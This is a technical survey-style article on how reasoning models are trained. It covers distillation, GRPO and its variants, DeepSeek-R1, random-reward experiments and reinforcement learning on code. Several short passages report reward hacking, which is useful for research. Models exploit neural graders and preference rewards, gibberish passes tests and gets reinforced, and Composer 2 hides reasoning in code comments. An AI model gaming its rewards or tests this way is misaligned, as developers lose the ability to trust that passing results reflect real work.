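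QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1, even though R1 scored higher on most of the tests, by as much as 23 points on one. Researchers have since begun to select traces according to what a particular student model can learn from. With QwQ-32B as the teacher and 1.2 million examples, the team's final model scored 53.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 38.0% for DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size.

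Together, the results suggest that about a thousand good traces can make a well-pretrained model reason at length, and hundreds of thousands more will make it considerably more accurate.

### Letting the student write

When a student learns from a teacher's traces, every step it practises follows text that the teacher wrote. In use, each step follows the student's own text, including its mistakes. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) describes this mismatch and the remedy, on-policy distillation. The student writes an attempt, and the teacher reads it and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. The training signal for a token is

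A = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

Training makes the token more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative.

One attempt at the primes problem wrongly included 9 but still earned the full reward by reaching 77. If the student gave the wrong "9" a probability of 0.2 and a good teacher would have given it 0.01, then A is log 0.05, or about −3.0, and training makes the student less likely to write "9" at that point. On-policy distillation thus lets the student practice on its own attempts, as in reinforcement learning, with the token-by-token feedback of imitation.

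Several 2026 recipes use on-policy distillation to combine specialists. Reinforcement learning in one subject often damages skills in another, so a developer can end up with a series of models that are each best at something different. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, used distillation rather than merging the specialists' parameters as the K2 Team did. They trained a 30-billion-parameter NVIDIA model with reinforcement learning, one area at a time. Partway through, they used three earlier versions of it as teachers: one for mathematics, one for chat, and one for tool use, science questions and following instructions. Each prompt went to the teacher for its subject. The mathematics teacher was the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning, so distillation restored mathematical skill that later training had eroded.

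The distillation stage was short, usually 40 to 50 training steps. On ArenaHard, a test of chat responses, 52 steps of distillation raised the score on hard prompts from 71.5 to 85.5. Reinforcement learning from human feedback reached 80.7 after 160 steps. Distillation had a small advantage in mathematics, scoring 92.0% on AIME 2025 compared with 91.0% for reinforcement learning from the same starting point. These comparisons somewhat favor distillation because they exclude the steps used to train the teachers.

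Other developers have adopted similar stages. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (June 2026) added one to avoid relying only on successive rounds of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V4 learned from more than ten teachers, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026). However, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that with this method, some benchmark scores peaked within a few steps and then fell.

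### Traces in pretraining and mid-training

Developers used to save reasoning traces for post-training, but many now introduce them earlier, as the Allen Institute did in Olmo 3's mid-training. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025), also from NVIDIA, tested how much the timing matters. The team pretrained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each and added reasoning data at different stages. Models pretrained with reasoning data stayed ahead after fine-tuning, even when the others received more fine-tuning data.

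Earlier traces only provide text to imitate. NVIDIA researchers have also used reinforcement learning as a pretraining objective. The model writes some brief reasoning before predicting the next token of an ordinary document. It is rewarded by how much the reasoning raises the log-probability of the token that actually follows, so the document serves as the answer key.

*Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026), from November, moves on-policy distillation into mid-training. At selected points in a document, the student model generates a continuation of up to 512 tokens, and a fixed teacher model rates the student's 16 most probable tokens at each position. The method doesn't need a verifier or problems with known answers, so in principle developers could apply it to almost any text.

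As these practices spread, experiments like LIMO become harder to interpret. A model that improves sharply after training on 817 examples may already have been trained on many similar traces. For this reason, DeepSeek repeated its reinforcement learning experiment on a model from August 2024, the month before OpenAI previewed o1, to be sure that the model's training data contained no output from a reasoning model.

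### The limits of imitation

A student model can learn the style of careful reasoning without learning to reason correctly. The loss weights every token equally, so one wrong digit among thousands of tokens adds little to it, while phrases such as "let me check" recur often and are easy to learn. DeepSeek says that the vivid first-person style of R1's traces mostly reflects its engineers' choices, and that users may trust it more than they should. In the s1 set, its creators graded only 53.6% of the traces as correct. The students' test scores still improved, which shows that they learned more than style, but a trace that looks thorough is weak evidence that its steps are correct.

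The results of imitation also depend heavily on the teacher. The s1 model fell slightly short of Gemini's 60.0% on AIME 2024, and DeepSeek's distilled models stayed below R1. A badly matched teacher can lead to much worse results. When Guha and colleagues used code solutions from Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, the student averaged 0.5% on coding tests, compared with 29.5% when QwQ-32B was the teacher. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond current abilities may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

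Distilling commercial models has also led to legal and political disputes. OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' outputs to build competing models, and in January 2025 the company said it had evidence that DeepSeek had done so. DeepSeek has said that it didn't deliberately train on such outputs, but that web pages in its pretraining data may have contained some. Defenders of distillation call it a standard technique that companies routinely use on their own models. Terms of use matter less for on-policy distillation, which requires the teacher's probabilities for text the student wrote. Commercial services rarely provide these, so developers mostly use open models or their own as teachers.

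Finally, a student may lose approaches it had before. *Muted Distillation* (2026) explains that the usual on-policy objective penalises the student for writing what the teacher wouldn't write, but not for abandoning approaches the teacher does use. Suppose a student solves the primes problem by pairing numbers in 30% of its attempts, and the teacher does so in 3%. The choice to start pairing gets a signal of log 0.1, or about −2.3, even when the attempt reaches the correct answer. Accuracy on a single attempt may well rise while the variety of methods shrinks, which would lower pass@k at large k.

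*Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a study from Apple, compared the teacher's signal with the update that would most increase the student's chance of success. The two matched much more closely on wrong attempts than on correct ones, where the teacher's signal tended to be noisy. Training for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash can partly address this by combining the teacher's scores with a reward for correct answers, so an unusual solution can still be rewarded if it works.

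## Rewarding reasoning that ends in a correct answer

Most of the reasoning traces that DeepSeek used to teach smaller models came from a model it had trained with RLVR, which rewards attempts that reach a correct answer. Most open work on RLVR uses some version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model.

### One update, step by step

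An update starts with a batch of questions. The model writes a group of attempts at each one (64 in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 for R1), and a verifier checks every answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. GRPO converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how well the attempt did compared with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage, so training raises the probability of tokens in the correct attempts and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones. The advantages add up to zero, so if all eight attempts open with the same sentence, the changes to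 that sentence's probability roughly cancel. Training mostly changes the probabilities of tokens where the correct attempts differ from the wrong ones.

The full objective, which training tries to maximize, is

J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) Σₜ [ min(r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A) − β·KL ]

G is the number of attempts, Lᵢ is the number of tokens in attempt i, and A is the advantage. The ratio r is the token's probability under the model being updated, divided by its probability under the model that wrote the attempt. The clip function keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With the common setting ε = 0.2, if a token's original probability was 0.50, raising it above 0.60 in a correct attempt or lowering it below 0.40 in a wrong one doesn't increase the objective any further. This keeps a handful of attempts from changing the model too much at once. The KL term measures how far the model has drifted from a reference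 copy, and β sets the size of the penalty.

When the attempts in a group are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, the chance that all eight attempts fail is 0.99⁸, or about 92%. With 16 attempts it is still 85%, and with 64 it is 53%. Problems that the model solves 99% of the time produce all-correct groups just as often. At a 50% success rate, fewer than 1% of groups of eight are all right or all wrong.

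GRPO's predecessor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict the final reward from a partly written attempt. This network is usually about as large as the model itself, and its task is hard because a model that reasons at length may later reverse what it has written. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead. In a comparison in *DeepSeek-R1*, PPO with default settings did much worse than GRPO on MATH but came close after tuning. GRPO's main advantage is therefore that it takes less compute and is simpler to run.

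### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

OpenAI had reported that o1's accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning, but it kept the method secret. DeepSeek published a working method in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave the peer-reviewed account of it in *Nature* that September.

R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A short prompt told the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another, but gave no advice on how to reason. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for using the tags. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it had no reliable way to check them. It also did not use neural networks to grade the reasoning problems,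 because it had found that models learn to exploit such graders during long training.

Training ran for 10,400 updates with 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and taking the most common answer among 16 attempts raised it to 86.7%. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. The run used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours, which would cost $202,000 at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, excluding the cost of the base model.

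The traces also grew steadily longer, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward did not depend on length. Longer attempts left room to check a result or try another approach, which presumably made them right more often. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and surged after step 8,000. In one trace, the model interrupts itself to reconsider, which DeepSeek calls an "aha moment".

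Two details help explain this. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, which caused both accuracy and length to jump. The surge in "wait" came at about the same time. DeepSeek also says the base model's pretraining data already contained a good deal of worked reasoning. Training therefore probably did more to increase how often R1-Zero checked its work and backtracked than to teach it these behaviours. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, similarly describes RLVR as turning behaviour that occasionally works in the base model into something the model does reliably.

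The results depended heavily on the size of the starting model. In DeepSeek's early experiments, models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters did not improve meaningfully on AIME, and they began repeating themselves as their responses grew longer. The method started to work well at 32 billion parameters and above.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-solution. The model also handled ordinary requests poorly because it had trained only on reasoning problems. DeepSeek made R1 in four further stages and tested the model after each.

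| Model | Latest training stage | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench | IF-Eval (instructions) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning from the base model | 77.9 | 75.8 | 50.0 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| Dev1 | Fine-tuning on a few thousand readable traces | 59.0 | 66.1 | 57.5 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 70.7 | 63.5 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
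| Dev3 | Fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 71.2 | 64.6 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on all kinds of task | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

Training on the small set of readable traces made the model better at following instructions but lowered its AIME score by 19 points. Reinforcement learning then recovered most of the loss. In that stage, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the right language, which kept the traces readable but slightly lowered performance. It also set the clipping limit ε to 10, far above the usual 0.2, because a tight limit excluded too many tokens from the update.

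For Dev3, DeepSeek went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on the 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning traces from the preceding reinforcement learning stage. Dev3 scored higher on AIME than Dev2. Once reinforcement learning has found good solutions, another model can learn them by imitation with little loss in performance, at least if it is the same size.

The last stage added rewards from two neural networks, one trained to predict which answers people would find helpful and one to judge safety. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) argues that this was feasible only after the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning robust. DeepSeek still limited the preference rewards to the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training with them led to reward hacking. This stage raised the chat score by 25 points and barely changed the mathematics scores.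 R1-Zero still scored higher than R1 on GPQA Diamond and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (88.1% to 78.8%), so the refinement may have reduced some reasoning ability.

### What the final answer leaves out

A reward for the final answer can credit a wrong step, as when a faulty list of primes still adds up to the correct answer, 77. It can also penalise correct reasoning, since a sound first page in a failed attempt gets the same −0.58 as the mistake that follows it.

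Training can still favor correct steps, because they lead to correct answers more often. Suppose half of a model's attempts at the primes problem list the primes correctly and 90% of those reach 77, while only 5% of the others do. The average reward is 0.475. Attempts with a correct list then have an average advantage of about +0.85, and the rest average −0.85. An attempt that reaches 77 from a wrong list still reinforces the error, but over many attempts training favors the correct list. This argument works only for steps that affect the answer. Training doesn't penalize a false remark that changes nothing later on, which is one reason researchers proposed CoT-Pass@K, a version of pass@k that counts an attempt as a success only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct.

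Luck matters more when guessing is easy. DeepSeek's training set included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options. If a model guesses among four options in eight attempts, it will get two right on average, and those two guesses receive the same advantage, +1.73, as two properly reasoned solutions would. Pure guesses mostly add noise, since over time they don't favor any single line of reasoning. Flawed reasoning that regularly leads to the right option is worse, because training keeps reinforcing it. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) recommends more options and more tempting wrong ones, so that bad reasoning usually ends in a wrong answer. Removing the options would also prevent guessing, but it would discard wrong answers that people designed to catch common mistakes.

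### Rewarding individual steps

An alternative is to score each step of a solution. *DeepSeekMath* tested this with a process reward model, a network trained to rate each step. A token's advantage was the sum of the normalised scores of its own step and all later steps, so a mistake counted against earlier steps but not later ones. On two benchmarks, a model with 1.3 billion parameters did better with step scores than with a single score per attempt. But a learned network supplied the scores in both versions, so the experiment didn't compare step scores with an exact check of the answer.

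DeepSeek tried process rewards again for R1 but gave them up. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step and harder to decide whether one is correct. Automatic labels were unreliable, and human labels were too slow to produce in bulk. According to *DeepSeekMath*, about 20% of the step labels in PRM800K are wrong, even though well-trained annotators produced them. The policy also learns to exploit the network that scores it, which then needs retraining. DeepSeek found process reward models useful for ranking finished answers, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale training. It also abandoned tree search, the technique behind the Go program AlphaGo, because text can continue in far too many ways and a network to guide the search was too hard to train.

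Newer methods try to score steps without a separate judge. *GRPO-VPS* (2026) bases the scores on how the model's confidence in the answer changes as it writes. This improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by an average of 31.0 points and shortened its outputs by 34%, beating both GRPO and a learned step scorer called Skywork. However, a wrong step that increases the model's confidence could still earn credit. The result weakens DeepSeek's general case against step rewards, since two of its three objections were that steps are hard to label and that a separate scorer takes extra resources, but it doesn't yet show that the approach works at R1's scale.

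### Repairs to GRPO

Other teams had trouble reproducing DeepSeek's results. Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University ran plain GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B and reached only 30% on AIME 2024, compared with DeepSeek's 47% from the same base model. *DAPO* (2025) describes the changes that took them to 50%, added one at a time:

| Change | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore attempts that hit the length limit | 36 |
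| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38 |
| Penalise attempts gradually as they near the length limit | 41 |
| Give every token equal weight | 42 |
| Replace groups that are all right or all wrong | 50 |

Each score is an average over 32 runs of the exam, so sampling noise is modest. But the size of each gain may depend on the order in which the changes were added, because the team didn't test most of them alone.

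**Loss of variety.** As training goes on, a model's attempts at the same question can become nearly identical. Researchers track this with entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. When entropy collapses, the model stops finding new solutions, and more of its groups become uniform. Clipping contributes by limiting how fast rare tokens can become more likely. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can rise all the way to 1 because its limit is 1.08. *DAPO* raises the upper limit on the ratio of new to old probability from 1.2 to 1.28. It keeps the lower limit, because loosening it would let training push rare tokens to zero. The increases compound, so a token that always rises by the maximum needs about 22 rounds of sampling to go from 0.01 to 0.5 under the old limit and about 16 under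 the new one.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports that a higher clipping limit alone wasn't enough to keep entropy stable while training a search agent. Entropy collapsed at step 30 in one version and exploded in the next two. Verma had more success with Clip-Cov, which excludes from the update some of the tokens that contribute most to the collapse, those that are already likely and have a high advantage.

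Discarding groups in which the attempts were all right or all wrong brought the largest gain in the table. The DAPO team kept sampling questions until it had a full batch of groups with both right and wrong attempts. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) notes that this takes extra computation. The DAPO team argues that the extra sampling adds little time, because a few very long attempts usually determine how long a batch takes, and reports that its model reached the same score sooner. Still, its claim to have beaten DeepSeek's result in half as many training steps somewhat overstates the method's efficiency, because each step required more attempts.

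Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each problem counts. If one attempt in eight is correct, it gets an advantage of +2.65, but if four are correct, each gets +1. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, with large groups, GRPO weights a small improvement in a problem's success rate p by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at 1% or 99%. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) treats this as a bias and removes the division in a variant called Dr. GRPO. The extra weight seems wasteful on problems the model has nearly mastered, but it may be desirable on hard ones. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) builds on DAPO and deliberately gives hard problems more weight.

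GRPO divides each attempt's contribution by its number of tokens, so a long wrong attempt is penalized less per token than a short one. If a wrong attempt has an advantage of −0.58, the penalty per token is 0.00058 at 1,000 tokens and 0.000058 at 10,000. Among correct attempts, the division favors short ones, which get more credit per token. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) finds that training on wrong attempts contributes significantly to longer outputs. Dr. GRPO removes the division, and DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so that each token counts equally.

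*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that some of the growth in R1-Zero's traces may have come from the formula and not from better reasoning. The objective printed in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each attempt as a whole and doesn't show the division by length, so outsiders can't tell how much the bias mattered. The bias seems unlikely to be the main cause, because accuracy rose along with length.

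Length limits can also penalize sound reasoning for being slow, because the system may cut off a long attempt and mark it wrong. The DAPO team first excluded these attempts from the update and later added a penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and grows to −1 at 20,480. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) uses DAPO as its baseline but omits this penalty and rewards only correctness.

Generating long attempts takes much of the time in this kind of training, so developers use each batch for several updates. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek generated 8,192 attempts at a time and split them among 16 updates, so the model had already changed 15 times by the last update. *DeepSeekMath* gives some evidence that training works better on attempts from a more recent version of the model. It compared fine-tuning a model on correct attempts from its starting version with fine-tuning it on correct attempts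 from its current version. The two methods did about equally well at first, but using the current version's attempts had a clear advantage later in training.

Clipping limits the damage from stale attempts by dropping a token from the update once its probability has moved too far in the intended direction. The dropped tokens are often rare ones that begin a change of approach, such as "However" or "Wait". CISPO, which Lambert lists in the recipe for MiniMax-M1, caps the weight of such a token but keeps it in the update. GSPO computes one ratio for the whole attempt instead of one per token. Verma credits it with preventing collapse in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. In these models, a small update can change which parameters process a token and so change its probability abruptly.

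### Gains from random rewards

In 2025, researchers found that a model still improved when they replaced the verifier with random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this work, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, with random rewards and 29.1 with correct ones. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the effect and also found gains from rewarding wrong answers. A Llama model trained the same way improved little or got worse.

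Random rewards carry no information about which attempts are right, so the updates that make attempts more likely and those that make them less likely should cancel on average. One explanation is that clipping stops them from cancelling. Its upper limit constrains rare tokens but not common ones, so training could amplify whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in computer code, which works well for it.

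Another explanation is contamination, since the model may have seen the test problems during pretraining. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could supply the rest for 54.6% of them, while Llama 3.1 8B could do so for 3.8%. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found signs of the same memorisation in Qwen3-8B, but none in Llama or OLMo, the Allen Institute's family of models. It also found that accuracy on the newer LiveMathBench rose only slightly, and that the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random.

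Contamination probably isn't the whole explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards with clipping mainly change the model's entropy, which can make the model more confident in reasoning it could already do. The researchers believe their training problems were absent from Qwen's data, but the model could still have memorised test problems, and they acknowledge that Qwen's own report concedes possible contamination of MATH. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) offers stronger evidence. It reports training a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on prompts that contained an instruction to solve a maths problem, followed by random tokens. Accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, although the training prompts contained no real problem that could have triggered a memorised answer. The result was very different without the instruction.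 The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Training apparently made the model more ready to use mathematical skills it already had.

Some of what looks like better reasoning after reinforcement learning may just be the model getting used to the standard chat format. *Reasoning or Memorization?* shows that Qwen base models score much lower when the questions use that format.

A Qwen model's gain on an old benchmark is thus weak evidence that its reward taught it to reason. This affects many papers that propose changes to GRPO, including DAPO, because Qwen2.5 came out several months after the AIME 2024 exam. Contamination doesn't readily explain why one variant beats another, but it makes the total improvement hard to interpret. It would help to include a control run with random rewards, a second family of models, and a test written after the base model's training ended.

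The case for R1 is much stronger. DeepSeek removed about six million texts from the mathematical part of its pretraining data because they overlapped with test problems, though it admits that this method misses paraphrases. More importantly, R1 solved 75% of the problems on AIME 2025, which took place after R1's release. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model built on the same base, solved 22%. The older Qwen2-Math-7B scored 18.1% on the same exam after DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning, compared with 4.6% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. The gains that Qwen2.5-Math-7B made from random rewards mostly disappeared on that exam.

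## Running code as a check and as a lesson

In mathematics, a verifier usually has only a final answer to compare. A program provides more information, because developers can run it, record what happens at each line and test it on new inputs. They use code as ordinary pretraining text, train models to predict records of its execution, and run it to decide which attempts earn a reward.

### Source code as pretraining text

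Code typically makes up 10 to 30% of a general-purpose model's pretraining data, as Zhao, Fang and colleagues note in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026). It clearly helps with programming, but researchers disagree about whether it improves reasoning in other subjects. *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023) reports that a 2.6-billion-parameter model trained partly on code did better on most reasoning tasks than a 13-billion-parameter text-only model. But the comparison wasn't fair, because the model with code was trained on about 42 billion tokens and the text-only models on about 26.5 billion, as Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen point out in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024).

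Petty and colleagues trained 374-million-parameter models on mixtures with different shares of code. In one series, they fixed the total at 132 billion tokens, so code replaced some of the English. In the other, they kept English at 132 billion tokens and added code. More code improved arithmetic and the translation of sentences into logical formulas. It made models worse at general knowledge questions and at rewriting active sentences as passive ones, even when code did not replace any English. When the total number of training tokens was fixed, the average effect on multiple-choice tasks was indistinguishable from chance, although the tasks that benefited most gained more than chance would explain.

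Later results are also mixed. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) pooled results from existing models and estimated that natural-language reasoning is best when code makes up 15 to 25% of the training data. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared shares of 25, 35 and 45%. More code went with worse physical common sense but better social reasoning, though three shares are too few to establish much of a trend.

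Zhao and colleagues used a much larger corpus, of 10 trillion tokens. They trained one model on everything and another with the standalone code replaced by more of all the other data. The model with code scored about 14% lower on mathematics benchmarks. It scored 47% lower on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, but almost the same on simple word problems. Because the model without code was also trained on more mathematics, the experiment shows only that the other data helped mathematics more than the same amount of code did, not that code damages mathematical ability.

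Zhao and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers credited code with gains that came from documents mixing code and explanation, or from web markup counted as code. Both of their models kept the mixed documents, so this comparison doesn't test the idea directly. In a second, more direct test, they trained a small classifier to recognise code and used it to pick out mathematical texts with a similar structure, which were long and heavily indented, with more steps in each derivation. Replacing some of the ordinary mathematics with these texts, while keeping the total share of mathematics the same, raised mathematics scores by about 18% on average and lowered coding scores by only about 1%. Some of the benefit may simply come from longer solutions.

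### Predicting what a program does

A model trained on programs as text learns which line usually comes next, but it gets little direct evidence of what that line does when it runs. *CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) describes Meta's attempt to supply that evidence to its Code World Model, an open model with 32 billion parameters.

Meta ran programs and saved the local variables after every line. One of its examples is a function that sets y to its first input, a, and then adds y × i to y for each i from 0 up to b − 1. With a = 1 and b = 3, the record looks like this:

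| What has changed before the line runs | Line that runs next |
|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 3 | `y = a` |
| y = 1 | `for i in range(b):` |
| i = 0 | `y += y * i` |
| nothing | `for i in range(b):` |
| i = 1 | `y += y * i` |
| y = 2 | `for i in range(b):` |
| i = 2 | `y += y * i` |
| y = 6 | `for i in range(b):` |
| nothing | `return y` |

The record ends with the returned value, 6. In training, the model gets the program and its inputs and learns to predict the rest of the record, one token at a time. Meta collected traces of more than 120 million Python functions, along with traces from competition programs and from the tests of over 21,000 software projects. It also had another model rewrite many of these traces as plain-language explanations, and discarded any explanation that ended with the wrong output.

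A second dataset contained 3 million records of language models fixing bugs in real projects. Some of the bugs were genuine, and Meta had inserted others, for instance by swapping two variables or deleting a return statement. Meta kept the failed attempts because the aim was to show how a computer responds to commands. It trained the model to predict the commands and about half of the computer's responses. NVIDIA, by contrast, found that training a model to predict tool output during mid-training gave worse results later. Meta's experiments don't isolate the effect of predicting the responses.

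Meta added all this data during mid-training, which covered 5 trillion tokens after 8 trillion of pretraining. It made up 30% of the mix. To measure its effect, the team trained 8-billion-parameter models on different combinations of data and tested them on CruxEval, which asks for a program's output or for an input that would produce a given output. After fine-tuning the models, the team also tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and requests from open-source projects.

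| Data added in mid-training | Predicting outputs | Predicting inputs | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 45.4 | 44.1 | 14.6 |
| Records of code changes from GitHub | 44.6 | 45.8 | 18.6 |
| The same, plus execution traces | 73.9 | 51.5 | 18.4 |
| The same, plus agents' bug fixes | 74.5 | 54.8 | 22.1 |

Training on execution traces made the models far better at predicting a program's output but didn't improve their ability to repair software. The gains in repair came from examples of people and agents changing code. These small models had no reinforcement learning, so traces might still help a model that gets it later, but Meta hasn't shown this.

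The full model predicted outputs correctly 87.7% of the time by writing out a trace and 94.3% by reasoning in ordinary language. The trace took fewer than half as many tokens, 497 against 1,164. Meta also had models judge whether each of 230 short programs would ever stop running. With reasoning, its model and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B both scored about 94%, so training on traces gave no visible advantage on this test.

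### Tests for a single program

The simplest way to reward code is to ask for one complete program and run it on stored inputs. For CWM, Meta used 81,000 competition problems. A program received a reward of 1 if it passed every test within the time and memory limits, and −1 otherwise. A program that failed one test out of fifty therefore received the same reward as one that didn't compile.

Yang and colleagues also used an all-or-nothing reward for Nemotron-Cascade 2, to discourage reward hacking. They trained on only 3,500 problems, after removing any that a strong open model solved in all eight attempts. They credit much of the benefit to combining hard problems with thorough tests.

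Their model earned gold-medal scores at two 2025 programming contests, the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) and the ICPC World Finals, where it solved 10 of 12 problems. It had many more tries than a person could make. For the olympiad, it could write up to 2,000 programs for each part of a problem, and it received the official judge's verdicts as feedback between rounds.

The same model was much weaker at ordinary software work. It solved 50.2% of the SWE-bench Verified problems, while Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which is about the same size and scored lower on the olympiad, solved 69.2%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, it scored 21.1% and the Qwen model scored 40.5%. A model can therefore excel at writing short, self-contained programs without being good at navigating a large project.

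### One repair from start to finish

Suppose someone once reported that a calendar library crashed when it added one year to 29 February, and the maintainers fixed the bug and wrote new tests. To make a training task, developers build a sandbox, an isolated computer that holds the project as it was just before the fix and the software needed to run it. They leave out the fix and the new tests.

The model receives the text of the report and some tools. In CWM's training, it could run shell commands, edit a file, create a file and submit its work. For the calendar bug, it might search for the function, open the file and write a short script that reproduces the crash. It might then change the function to return 28 February and rerun the script along with the project's existing tests. If a test fails, perhaps because the edit also affected ordinary February dates, the model revises its work.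 CWM had up to 128 turns and about 131,000 tokens to complete this process. It then submitted the difference between the old and new files, with a short explanation.

The environment then runs the hidden tests. Some, such as a test that adds a year to 29 February 2024, failed before the maintainers' fix and must now pass. Others passed before and must keep passing, so that the repair doesn't break the rest of the library. If three tests must start passing and 200 must keep passing, a repair that passes 202 of the 203 counts as a failure.

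Meta gave CWM a reward of 1 for an attempt that passed every hidden test. For failed attempts, it adapted an idea from SWE-RL, an earlier project that rewarded a model according to how closely its edit resembled the maintainers' edit. A failed repair received 0 if the similarity was above 0.5 and −1 otherwise. Because similarity counts only when the tests fail, a correct repair still gets full credit even if it looks nothing like the maintainers' edit.

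This lets the model learn from problems it can't yet solve. Suppose all eight attempts fail but three change roughly the right lines. The average reward is −0.625. Meta subtracts this average from each reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so if the attempts are equally long, those three get an advantage of +0.625 and the other five get −0.375. With a plain pass-or-fail reward, all eight would have an advantage of zero.

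Before Meta's model had seen any successful examples in the right format, it made so many mistakes in its tool calls that it solved almost no tasks. To get it started, the team trained it with reinforcement learning, fine-tuned an earlier copy of the model on the best successful attempts, and repeated the process. Over three rounds, the fine-tuned model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 30% to 43%.

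The fine-tuned model had never solved 5,700 of the 12,600 training tasks, despite at least 32 attempts at each. For these tasks, Meta put the hidden test in the prompt, which raised the success rate to about 30%, and removed it later in training. Meta also had to discard attempts that contained gibberish, because some of them passed the tests and the reward was making gibberish more common.

### Training on the work users ask for

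Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trained Composer 2 in a copy of its own product. The company started from Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model with about a trillion parameters, and trained it further on code before reinforcement learning (*Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor Research Team, 2026). The model could read and edit files, run commands, and search the project and the web. Its tasks included more than fixing bugs, to reflect what Cursor's users do.

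Cursor trains with a procedure similar to GRPO and uses each task only once. The reward covers correctness, brevity and good programming practice, which is one reason Cursor doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all the attempts in a group were correct and their rewards differed by only a hundredth of a point because of style, the division would turn that difference into an advantage as large as the one between success and failure.

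Cursor also penalises effort, using this formula:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x combines the number of tokens, tool calls and turns, while k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, for example, the penalty is 2 at x = 3, 4 at x = 8 and 6 at x = 15. Each further unit of effort adds less to the penalty than the one before, so the penalty discourages wasted effort on an easy request but does little to stop the model from working through a hard one. Cursor adjusted other rewards as problems appeared, such as when the model began leaving long stretches of reasoning in code comments or when it stopped using any tool except the command line.

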